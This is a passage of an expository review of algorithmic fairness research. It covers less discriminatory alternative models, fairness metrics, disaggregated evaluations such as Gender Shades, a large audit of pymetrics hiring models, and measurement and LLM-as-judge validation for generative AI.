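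Barocas co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) with a group that included Pauline Kim, who proposed the classification-bias reading of Title VII. They argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists, but that developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find it. They conclude that companies should have a legal duty to search for such alternatives before they use a model in employment, housing or credit. Under their proposal, an employer claiming business necessity would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. Regulators could also require companies to search and to adopt what they find.

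The duty would relieve plaintiffs of a task they can rarely perform. A rejected applicant has neither the company's data nor the money and computing power to build a rival model, whereas developers train and compare candidate models anyway. No court had ruled on such a duty when the article appeared. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) notes that several federal and state regulators had told firms to search. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact enforcement.

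Black and colleagues use the online lending company Upstart as their case study. In 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let an outside law firm monitor its lending model for discrimination. The monitor found models with smaller gaps in approval rates, but it and Upstart disagreed about whether those models predicted well enough. A duty to search for such models would not have resolved this, because someone would still have to decide when two models count as equally good.

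### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

Laufer and colleagues show that comparing two models' measured accuracy and selection rates can't be the whole test for a less discriminatory model. Once a model is in use, a court can see whom it selected, but can learn outcomes only for those people. The court would therefore have to measure accuracy on the company's development records and disparity on the actual applicants. If no two people have identical records, there is always a rule that selects exactly the people in the development records who turned out well, and every actual applicant. That rule has perfect accuracy and no disparity on these measures, but it is useless because the company can't hire everyone.

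A judge would reject that rule at once, but ordinary models can have a milder form of the same fault. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar person on record, also makes no errors on the data it learned from. Developers guard against this by testing a model on data held back during training. In a lawsuit, no data can be treated as held back, because the plaintiff may have seen all of it when she built her model.

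Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its expected performance on new people. A court must be able to *reasonably project* that the alternative will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. If a company with little data uses a simple formula and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network, better results on old records should not be enough, because the network is more likely to have memorised them. The definition is sensible, but it sets no numerical threshold for a court to apply, and experts for the two sides could argue about it much as Upstart and its monitor did.

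Which data to use also depends on what the court wants to achieve. Two models may look identical during development, and only data from later applicants may show that one has the smaller gap. The company could not have known this, so Laufer and colleagues would judge its past conduct on the development data alone. The newer data are clearly relevant to deciding which model it should use from now on.

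#### How small the gap can be

Accuracy and base rates limit how far any model can reduce the disparity. In the two-group example, a perfect model would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Rejecting one qualified person from group A, or accepting one unqualified person from group B, narrows the gap by one point and adds one error. Equal selection rates therefore require at least 30 errors in 200 decisions, so accuracy can be at most 85%. A 90% accurate model would have a gap of at least 10 points.

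Laufer and colleagues prove the general version. They measure a model's value to the company as $U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily false positives count. If the company may randomise some decisions, an equally valuable model with no gap exists exactly when the original's value is at most

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

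Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates ($BR_1$ and $BR_2$), and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. In the example, if $\lambda$ is 130/70, ranking models by $U$ gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The threshold is then about 0.57, which corresponds to the 85% above, and the original model scores only 0.43.

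An employer whose model is 80% accurate therefore can't say that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues expect the limit to matter only for extremely accurate models. But the theorem assumes full knowledge of who is qualified, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the better model from real data.

#### How hard the search is

A company might also object that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any better model exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. The proof relates this problem to that of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact total.

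The difficulty mostly disappears if a near-optimal answer is enough. With full information about the population, a company can efficiently get as close to the smallest possible gap as it likes. If the law counted only significant improvements as LDAs, a company that got close enough would be safe. A plaintiff who found a large improvement would have good evidence that the company had not searched properly.

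Laufer and colleagues also tried some very simple searches on two standard datasets, Adult (predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year) and German Credit (predicting creditworthiness). For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, either on random resamples of the training data or, for some of the random forests, with different random seeds. They then sampled up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and checked it on another. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

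| Dataset | Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in value to the company ($U$) | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest, new seeds | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
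| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.4 | −0.006 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest, new seeds | +0.2 | −0.003 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1.3% |

On the Adult dataset, every search reduced the gap, and with random forests the company would also have gained accuracy. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a tiny initial gap, none of the changes was significant. The searches there found the best of 100 models about 1% of the time, as often as random choice would.

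These results support a duty to search, but they give little reason to expect much from retraining alone. In the hiring example, the alternative cuts the original model's 18-point gap by 10 points, and no search in the table came near that reduction. Developers could do better by making a small gap part of what the model optimises, or by dropping features that act as proxies. The last column also matters for litigation, because a company that searches honestly will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against treating such a rejection as a sign of wrongdoing.

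### When enforcing a criterion does harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that most fairness criteria are poor rules for designing a model. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if it helps, and then apply one cut-off to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge would detain every defendant with at least a 50% risk. Error rates will then differ between groups whose members have different risks. To equalise them, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people in one group or release some high-risk people in another.

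Ignoring group membership can also do harm. COMPAS did not take sex into account, and in Broward County fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who relied on the score would have detained women while releasing men who were more dangerous.

An expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), applies the argument to a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. The paper proves that, for natural ways of weighing those goals, several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another the college could have chosen. One criterion would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that a 2019 bill in Idaho, which did not pass, sought equal error rates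 in the tools that courts use before trial.

This is a strong argument against forcing a gap to zero regardless of the consequences. It is weaker against a search for LDAs, which keeps the model's accuracy from falling. Some applicants can still lose, however. In the hiring example, the alternative model rejects three additional qualified people from group A. The single cut-off also depends on accurate estimates of risk or merit, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that biased outcome data can distort these estimates.

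The textbook agrees with much of this. Narayanan summarises its position as treating every fairness metric as "at best" a diagnostic that can reveal a problem, and never as a constraint to satisfy. One reason is that a metric can't identify the cause of a disparity. The same selection rates could come from a prejudiced manager or from unequal schooling, which would call for quite different remedies.

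Another reason is that a decision can be illegitimate even when it treats groups equally. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people should ask whether to use a system at all before comparing its effects on different groups. A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would satisfy both independence and separation, because everyone would have the same chance. Narayanan suspects that some real products are not much better than random selection. Their vendors advertise bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent researchers test whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate greatly raised the score.

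## Testing AI systems group by group

A *disaggregated evaluation* assesses and reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call such evaluations "conceptually simple", but most of the paper is about how they can go wrong.

They begin with a test set of 100 people, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. The system is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B, yet its overall accuracy is a respectable 90%.

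Ten people is a very small sample, though. A system that was right about 31% of group B in the long run would still get all ten wrong about one time in forty, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on group B runs from 0 to about 31%. The disparity here is clear despite that uncertainty, because 90 correct out of 90 puts the accuracy for group A at 96% or more. But if the system had been right about eight of the ten, the interval would run from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish a useless system from an excellent one.

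### The choices behind a result

The paper's main example is *Gender Shades*, a study by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) of three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* reported that the programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The companies then worked to reduce the disparities, and one later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI.

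Evaluators first choose a goal. A *confirmatory* evaluation tests a stated hypothesis and aims at conclusive evidence, so it must account for everything else that could affect performance. An *exploratory* one looks for patterns that need further testing. Barocas and colleagues judge that most well-known evaluations are exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. They don't classify *Gender Shades* by name, but its dataset was built from scraped images, and they say most such datasets can't support a confirmatory evaluation. The programs did fail on those photographs, but it is less certain how much of the gap came from skin tone and how much from something that varied with it.

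Evaluators also have to choose the groups. Race and gender are social categories that matter because they define some of the most disadvantaged groups in society. But assigning people to them from appearance is error-prone and can be insulting. Using observable traits such as skin tone avoids some of these problems, but a finding about skin tone may not hold for race. Buolamwini and Gebru combined a social category, gender, with an observable trait, skin tone. Error rates were higher for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so studying either factor alone would have understated the problem. But each added factor leaves fewer people in each group.

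Then there are the factors that nobody set out to study, such as lighting, glasses or hairstyle. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle them:

- **Reflect real use.** The evaluator tests on people and conditions like those the system will meet. This is the easiest way, but chance correlations can mislead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition missed more matches for Asian people, then noted that the time between the paired photographs might explain it.
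- **Hold them constant.** The evaluator might test only people without glasses. Any remaining gap is more likely to come from the groups themselves, but the test misses gaps that appear only when people wear glasses.
- **Vary them.** The evaluator covers a range of values for each factor and reports or models the results for each combination. This gives the most conclusive evidence and needs the most data.

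*Gender Shades* held pose and lighting roughly constant by using official portraits of members of parliament. It did not account for age, facial expression, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution. Poor lighting impairs face detection more for darker skin. If it affects gender classifiers the same way, the accuracy gap between darker and lighter skin may be larger in ordinary snapshots than the study found.

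Buolamwini and Gebru built a dataset of portraits from parliamentary websites in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one standard face dataset and 4.4% of another. Scraping is one of four possible ways to get data, and each has drawbacks.

| Source | Main advantage | Group labels | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often missing, so someone has to guess them | Evaluators can rarely contact the people in it |
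| Data scraped from the web | Evaluators can pick sources that balance the groups | Often missing | A photographer's licence is not the subject's consent |
| Records from the system's own use | Reflects real conditions | Sometimes missing, with few people in some groups | Contact is sometimes possible, but companies may feel less need to ask |
| New data collected from participants | Evaluators control who takes part and under what conditions | Participants can state their own group | Easy to ask for and to pay for, but expensive, and it puts a burden on disadvantaged groups |

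The choice of metric can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. If a face-recognition system controls an office door, false positives let strangers in and false negatives lock employees out, so an evaluation that reports only one type of error leaves out one of these harms. Suppose the system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The absolute gap is 9 percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be locked out. The same results reported as success rates are 99% and 90%, which makes the disparity look small. In *Gender Shades*, one program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, at least 43 times its error rate for lighter-skinned men.

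Barocas and colleagues recommend statistical methods that express uncertainty, especially in confirmatory work. Regression models can estimate the effects of several factors at once and account for repeated data from one person, such as many recordings of the same speaker. Decision trees can search for combinations of traits on which a system does badly, but they will also find patterns that are due to chance. No method can separate the effects of two factors that always occur together. If everyone in glasses was also photographed in bad light, the data can't show which caused the errors.

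The other five choices need less explanation:

- **Who:** Outsiders have more credibility and developers have more access; *Gender Shades* had one author at MIT and one at Microsoft Research, as its title page shows, and Microsoft made one of the three programs.
- **When:** Developers can test a system before release, while outsiders usually have to wait until it is on sale.
- **Which component:** Testing the whole system shows what users will experience, and testing its parts helps to find the cause.
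- **Where:** A laboratory test leaves out the people who act on the system's output.
- **How openly:** Publishing everything lets others check the work but also lets them misuse the data, so Buolamwini and Gebru limited their dataset to non-commercial research, which prevented companies from testing their own products on it.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the right answers. Barocas and colleagues admit that the "ground truth" labels may be wrong because of poor measurement or discrimination. If nobody can tell how wrong they are, the results of an evaluation will be "meaningless, no matter how carefully it was designed". The problem is minor when the question is whether two photographs show the same person, but serious in hiring, where the labels may be the opinions of biased supervisors.

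### What happened when product teams tried it

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, then helped test its advice with the people who would have to follow it. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed product managers and then ran two 90-minute workshops, adapted from the 2021 paper, with each of the seven teams that completed the study.

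Most teams had no standard metric. One team built a tool that predicts what users will type next and judged it by how often users accepted its suggestions. The team's manager thought this revealed little about harm. A team working on fraud detection had to choose between auditors, who wanted a strict model, and money-transfer companies, who didn't want almost every client flagged. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the people whom the system might wrongly flag for fraud took no part in the discussion.

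Teams wanted advice from affected people and from experts on which groups to test, but their usual procedures reached only customers and users, so they relied on their own experience. Privacy rules also kept them from collecting demographic information, so several teams considered asking their own colleagues to supply it. One participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

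In setting priorities, teams considered how severe a harm seemed, but also how easily they could fix it and how bad it would look in a headline. One team discussed British English because it could fix problems there quickly, although nobody thought its speakers were especially badly served. Companies also released products first in their most profitable markets, and fairness work tended to follow the same order.

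People in the workshops asked for a company-wide list of groups to consider and a central store of test data. Both would help, but neither would remove the pressure to release quickly. No team had discussed the material on its own between the two workshops. Those who attended were volunteers, mostly working on language products, and less interested teams probably do less. The 2021 paper says the best way to do a confirmatory evaluation is to collect new data from participants, but a manager on one of these teams said that they "barely have access to datasets to begin with".

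### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a hiring system in use, which outsiders rarely get. They came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers usually rejected the rest. Its agreement with the researchers gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research.

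Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule together with a test of statistical significance. With all the applications pooled, every group passed. Among the four largest groups, Black applicants had the lowest selection rate, 52.5%, which is 0.90 times the white rate of 58.3%. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier paper. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide a failure in one job. For example, if an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and 50 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for another, the first job has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, but the pooled ratio is 0.91.

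The table shows what they found when they tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

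A researcher who runs hundreds of tests will find some failures by chance, so the correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After this correction, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants still went to positions with adverse impact against their group. This happened even though the games do not overtly reveal race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

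About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They very likely did undercount the people affected, but their percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. The researchers also had no information on how well any applicant would have done the job. Their results could support the first step of a disparate impact case, but they can't show whether the models predict less accurately for Black applicants or whether a less discriminatory model was available.

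They also found that 4% of the applicants who tried for ten positions were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. A breakdown by race would miss this too, because those applicants need not share a protected characteristic.

### Why equal performance can mislead

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that neither a performance gap between groups nor equal performance reliably shows whether a model is fair. They assume that the goal is to predict as accurately as possible for every group. Even the best possible model will then usually perform unequally if the groups' circumstances differ, much as a single cut-off for everyone produces unequal error rates.

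Suppose the customer-support company from the earlier example knows only whether each applicant has done support work before. Among applicants with experience, 90% succeed, compared with 40% of those without it, and these rates are the same for men and women. The best model predicts success for experienced applicants and failure for everyone else, so its predictions are correct for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. If 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women have experience, the model's accuracy is 84% for men and 75% for women, even though it treats equally experienced men and women identically.

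The remedy is to compare like with like. Half the women have experience, so the evaluator reweights all 200 applicants until half of them do. Accuracy in the reweighted population is also 75%, which means that experience explains the gap. In general, for group $a$,

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,m]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = P(A=a \mid V)$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure (1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one), and $V$ is whatever the evaluator controls for. If $T_a$ is zero, differences in $V$ account for the gap.

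Choosing $V$ requires an assumption about causes. If the same facts about a person lead to the same chance of success in every group, the evaluator should control for those facts. If base rates differ but successful people look alike in every group, and so do unsuccessful people, the evaluator can control for the outcome, provided the model doesn't use group membership. In other cases, neither control is enough. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. People's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap in predictions of who earns over $50,000, but generally not the gap in predictions of who has public health insurance.

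People missing from the data cause a worse problem. Suppose the support company dismisses struggling women within weeks, before it opens a file on them, but gives struggling men a full year. The women in its records will look more successful than women in general, and a model that fits those records perfectly will be wrong about future applicants. Pfohl and colleagues show that in such cases neither a disaggregated evaluation nor their own reweighting is reliable without explicit assumptions about how people ended up in the data.

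They also concede that the reweighting can make a bad model look acceptable. In the example, any model that ignores sex would pass once the evaluator controlled for experience, even one that was wrong about nearly all the inexperienced applicants. The company could have asked those applicants for more information and found the 40% who would succeed. If it never did, more of the resulting errors would fall on women, and the evaluator would attribute the gap to experience.

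Barocas and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2021. Their advice on lighting, glasses and hairstyle is also about comparing like with like, and they warned about wrong labels. But they treated other factors mainly as obstacles to finding out whether a gap is genuine. Pfohl and colleagues add that a genuine gap can remain even with perfect data and the best possible model, so equality is a poor benchmark. Barocas and colleagues are more careful on one point, since explaining a gap statistically doesn't make it acceptable. If a face-recognition system fails on hairstyles that are more common among women, they think it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, because the link between hairstyle and gender is not an accident.

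### Systems with no single right answer

The 2021 paper left out systems whose output stereotypes or demeans people, and it assumed that every test question has a correct answer. Both limits are a problem when evaluating chatbots. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which Barocas wrote with 19 others, proposes borrowing the methods social scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy or ideology.

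They separate four levels, using text that demeans social groups as their example. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by that phrase. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, which might name certain groups and count patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The *measurement instruments* are the tools for counting these patterns, such as instructions for human annotators, and the *measurements* are the resulting numbers. Keeping the definition separate from the tools lets people without technical training challenge it. For example, a disabled person might point out that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

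Because there are no agreed labels to check against, an evaluator has to collect several kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. One check is whether the scores track demeaning text in particular or only general hostility. Another is what happens when the measurement is used, since a filter built on it might block disabled users who want help writing about their own lives. Wallach and colleagues criticise two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for leaving crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a factually true generalisation is a stereotype. The criticism is convincing, but theirs is a position paper and does not test whether evaluations that follow its framework are better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which Barocas also co-wrote, makes a related argument about comparing how often attacks on different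 AI systems succeed.

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's output, and they check the grader against human ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider items for which more than one rating is reasonable in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. When forced to choose one label for a borderline comment, human raters may tend to say "not toxic" and the model "toxic". They then appear to disagree, although both would accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In the paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge chosen using the usual checks performed 34% worse than the one chosen using their method.

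Combining the ratings into one label can also hide a group's view. Suppose three of ten raters find a comment toxic, and they are the only raters from the group it describes. The creators of the toxicity dataset labeled a comment toxic only if at least half its raters did, so this one would count as harmless. With a 30% cut-off, it would count as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues treat choosing the cut-off as a policy decision.
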